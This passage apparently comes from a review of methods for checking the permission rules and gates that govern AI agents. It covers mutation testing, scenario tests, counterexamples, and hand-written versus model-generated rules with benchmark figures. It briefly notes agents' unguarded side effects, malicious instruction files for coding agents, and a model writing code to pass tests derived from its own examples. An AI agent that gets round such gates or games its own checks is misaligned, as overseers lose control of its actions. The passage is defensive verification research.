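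*RAISE* (2026) has a similar limit. A solver confirms that the paper's reference rules satisfy a generated list of checks, but not that the list matches the written requirement. To check that match, a model reviews a sample of the cases, and people review some of that sample.

In mutation testing, a tester makes a small deliberate change to the rules and then runs the team's tests. If all the tests still pass, they would also miss the same change made by mistake. In the shop example, the tester could delete the correct rule "deny ¬P". If the parcel has come back in every test, the tests still pass, although the agent would now also pay customers who have kept the goods.

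Jing applied this method to a gate that had twice decided all 61 of its main test cases correctly. A larger collection of tests that included those cases detected 46 of 50 deliberate changes. One of the four missed changes altered how the gate handles paths through symbolic links (file names that point to another location), and the tests missed it because none of them declared such a path. Whether the tests detected another of the four depended on which files were on the test machine, and deleting one file raised the detection rate from 92% to 94%.

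*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) explains that measuring how much code the tests run is no substitute for mutation testing, because a test can run a piece of code without detecting a fault in it. Its 14 kinds of change include changes to the tools an agent may use. *Text2NGAC* (2026) uses mutation to test the checker as well. It makes eight kinds of change to correct access rules, such as adding a permission that conflicts with a ban, and tests whether a verifier detects them. This exposed a gap in the project's own verifier and took about 18 seconds of computing per dataset.

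Independent scenarios are sample calls whose correct outcomes someone works out from the policy without looking at the rules. They should include calls that must be allowed, because otherwise a gate that refuses every call would pass. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Zwerdling and colleagues in which a model rewrites its code until the code passes tests derived from the model's own examples. A separate set of 61 hand-written tests then measures the quality of the result.

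Running scenarios with the real tools can also uncover hidden effects and unguarded routes, if someone observes more than the gate's decisions. Jing compared the test files before and after each of 65 small programs ran. Without the gate, 25 programs changed something they shouldn't have, but none did with it. All eight harmless programs still worked with the gate in place. This comparison can't detect effects outside the file system, such as data sent over a network.

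Reviewing counterexamples takes less preparation. A solver compares the shop's rules with an earlier version or a stated requirement and returns a concrete case, such as an $80 refund for a customer who still has the goods. Most people would spot the mistake faster in that example than in the formula. But if an atom is misleading, the counterexample might show only "requested by the user: yes", and the reviewer would have no reason to object.

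Some permissions are unnecessary even though they aren't logically redundant. *Aletheia* (2026) looks for them in the instruction files that coding agents read. It runs the same task with and without one requested permission, and flags the permission if both results pass the task's tests. The method detected all 314 malicious files in its evaluation and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. A passing result shows only that the tested task doesn't need the permission, so the method would also flag a permission meant for a rare emergency.

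### Hand-written and generated rules

Generated rules often look right but differ from the policy in a detail. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a request to let developers read project files. A model might allow everything that matches `project-*` when the files are in `project-data/*`. Both patterns are valid, so a checker cannot detect the error without information about where the files are. Generated rule sets can also contain reversed rules and the inoperable rules described earlier.

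People seem more likely to leave clauses out, because each rule takes them time to write. In the medical benchmark that Mondl and colleagues used, researchers had hand-coded only 23 of 88 policy rules. The generated set was broader, but it blocked nearly every run that tried to change a record. The researchers may also have skipped some rules because they were hard to enforce, so the count doesn't measure carelessness.

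Subtle errors and omissions occur in both hand-written and generated rule sets. *Neurosymbolic Characterization* notes that subtle errors are not specific to generated policies, and the cabin mistake appeared in both airline sets. Omissions are also common in generated sets. In the retail recordings, the hand-written rules blocked 190 calls, and the generated rules blocked only 153 of these. Yu and colleagues also cite results for AgentSpec, in which a model wrote safety rules for embodied agents such as robots. Those rules had a precision of about 96% and a recall of about 71%, so they were rarely wrong when they flagged something but missed more than a quarter of what they should have flagged.

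The most direct comparison comes from the airline domain, where the same agent worked under three different sets:

| Source of the rules | Rules enforced | Tasks completed | Tasks completed in all five trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | 0 | 39.2% | 20.0% |
| people | 16 | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| small model with NOMOS | 10 | 47.6% | 32.0% |
| frontier model with NOMOS | 14 | 46.4% | 30.0% |

Of the differences among the three rule sets, only the 4.8-point difference between the small model's set and the hand-written set in the third column is larger than chance would explain. This difference doesn't show that the generated rules are more accurate. A set with fewer restrictions may let an agent finish more tasks. Yu and colleagues also used the hand-written set to count violations, so they couldn't fairly count violations under that set. They had only one hand-written set, for 50 tasks.

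Results for generated rules also depend heavily on the model. Vatsa and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which models reconstructed existing access policies. Models without a reasoning step produced an equivalent policy in 45.8% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 93.7%. They report no comparable figure for people, so this evidence doesn't show whether a careful engineer or a current model makes fewer mistakes. A fair comparison would need several people and several models to write rules for the same policies, and judges to test those rules on scenarios that none of the writers had seen.
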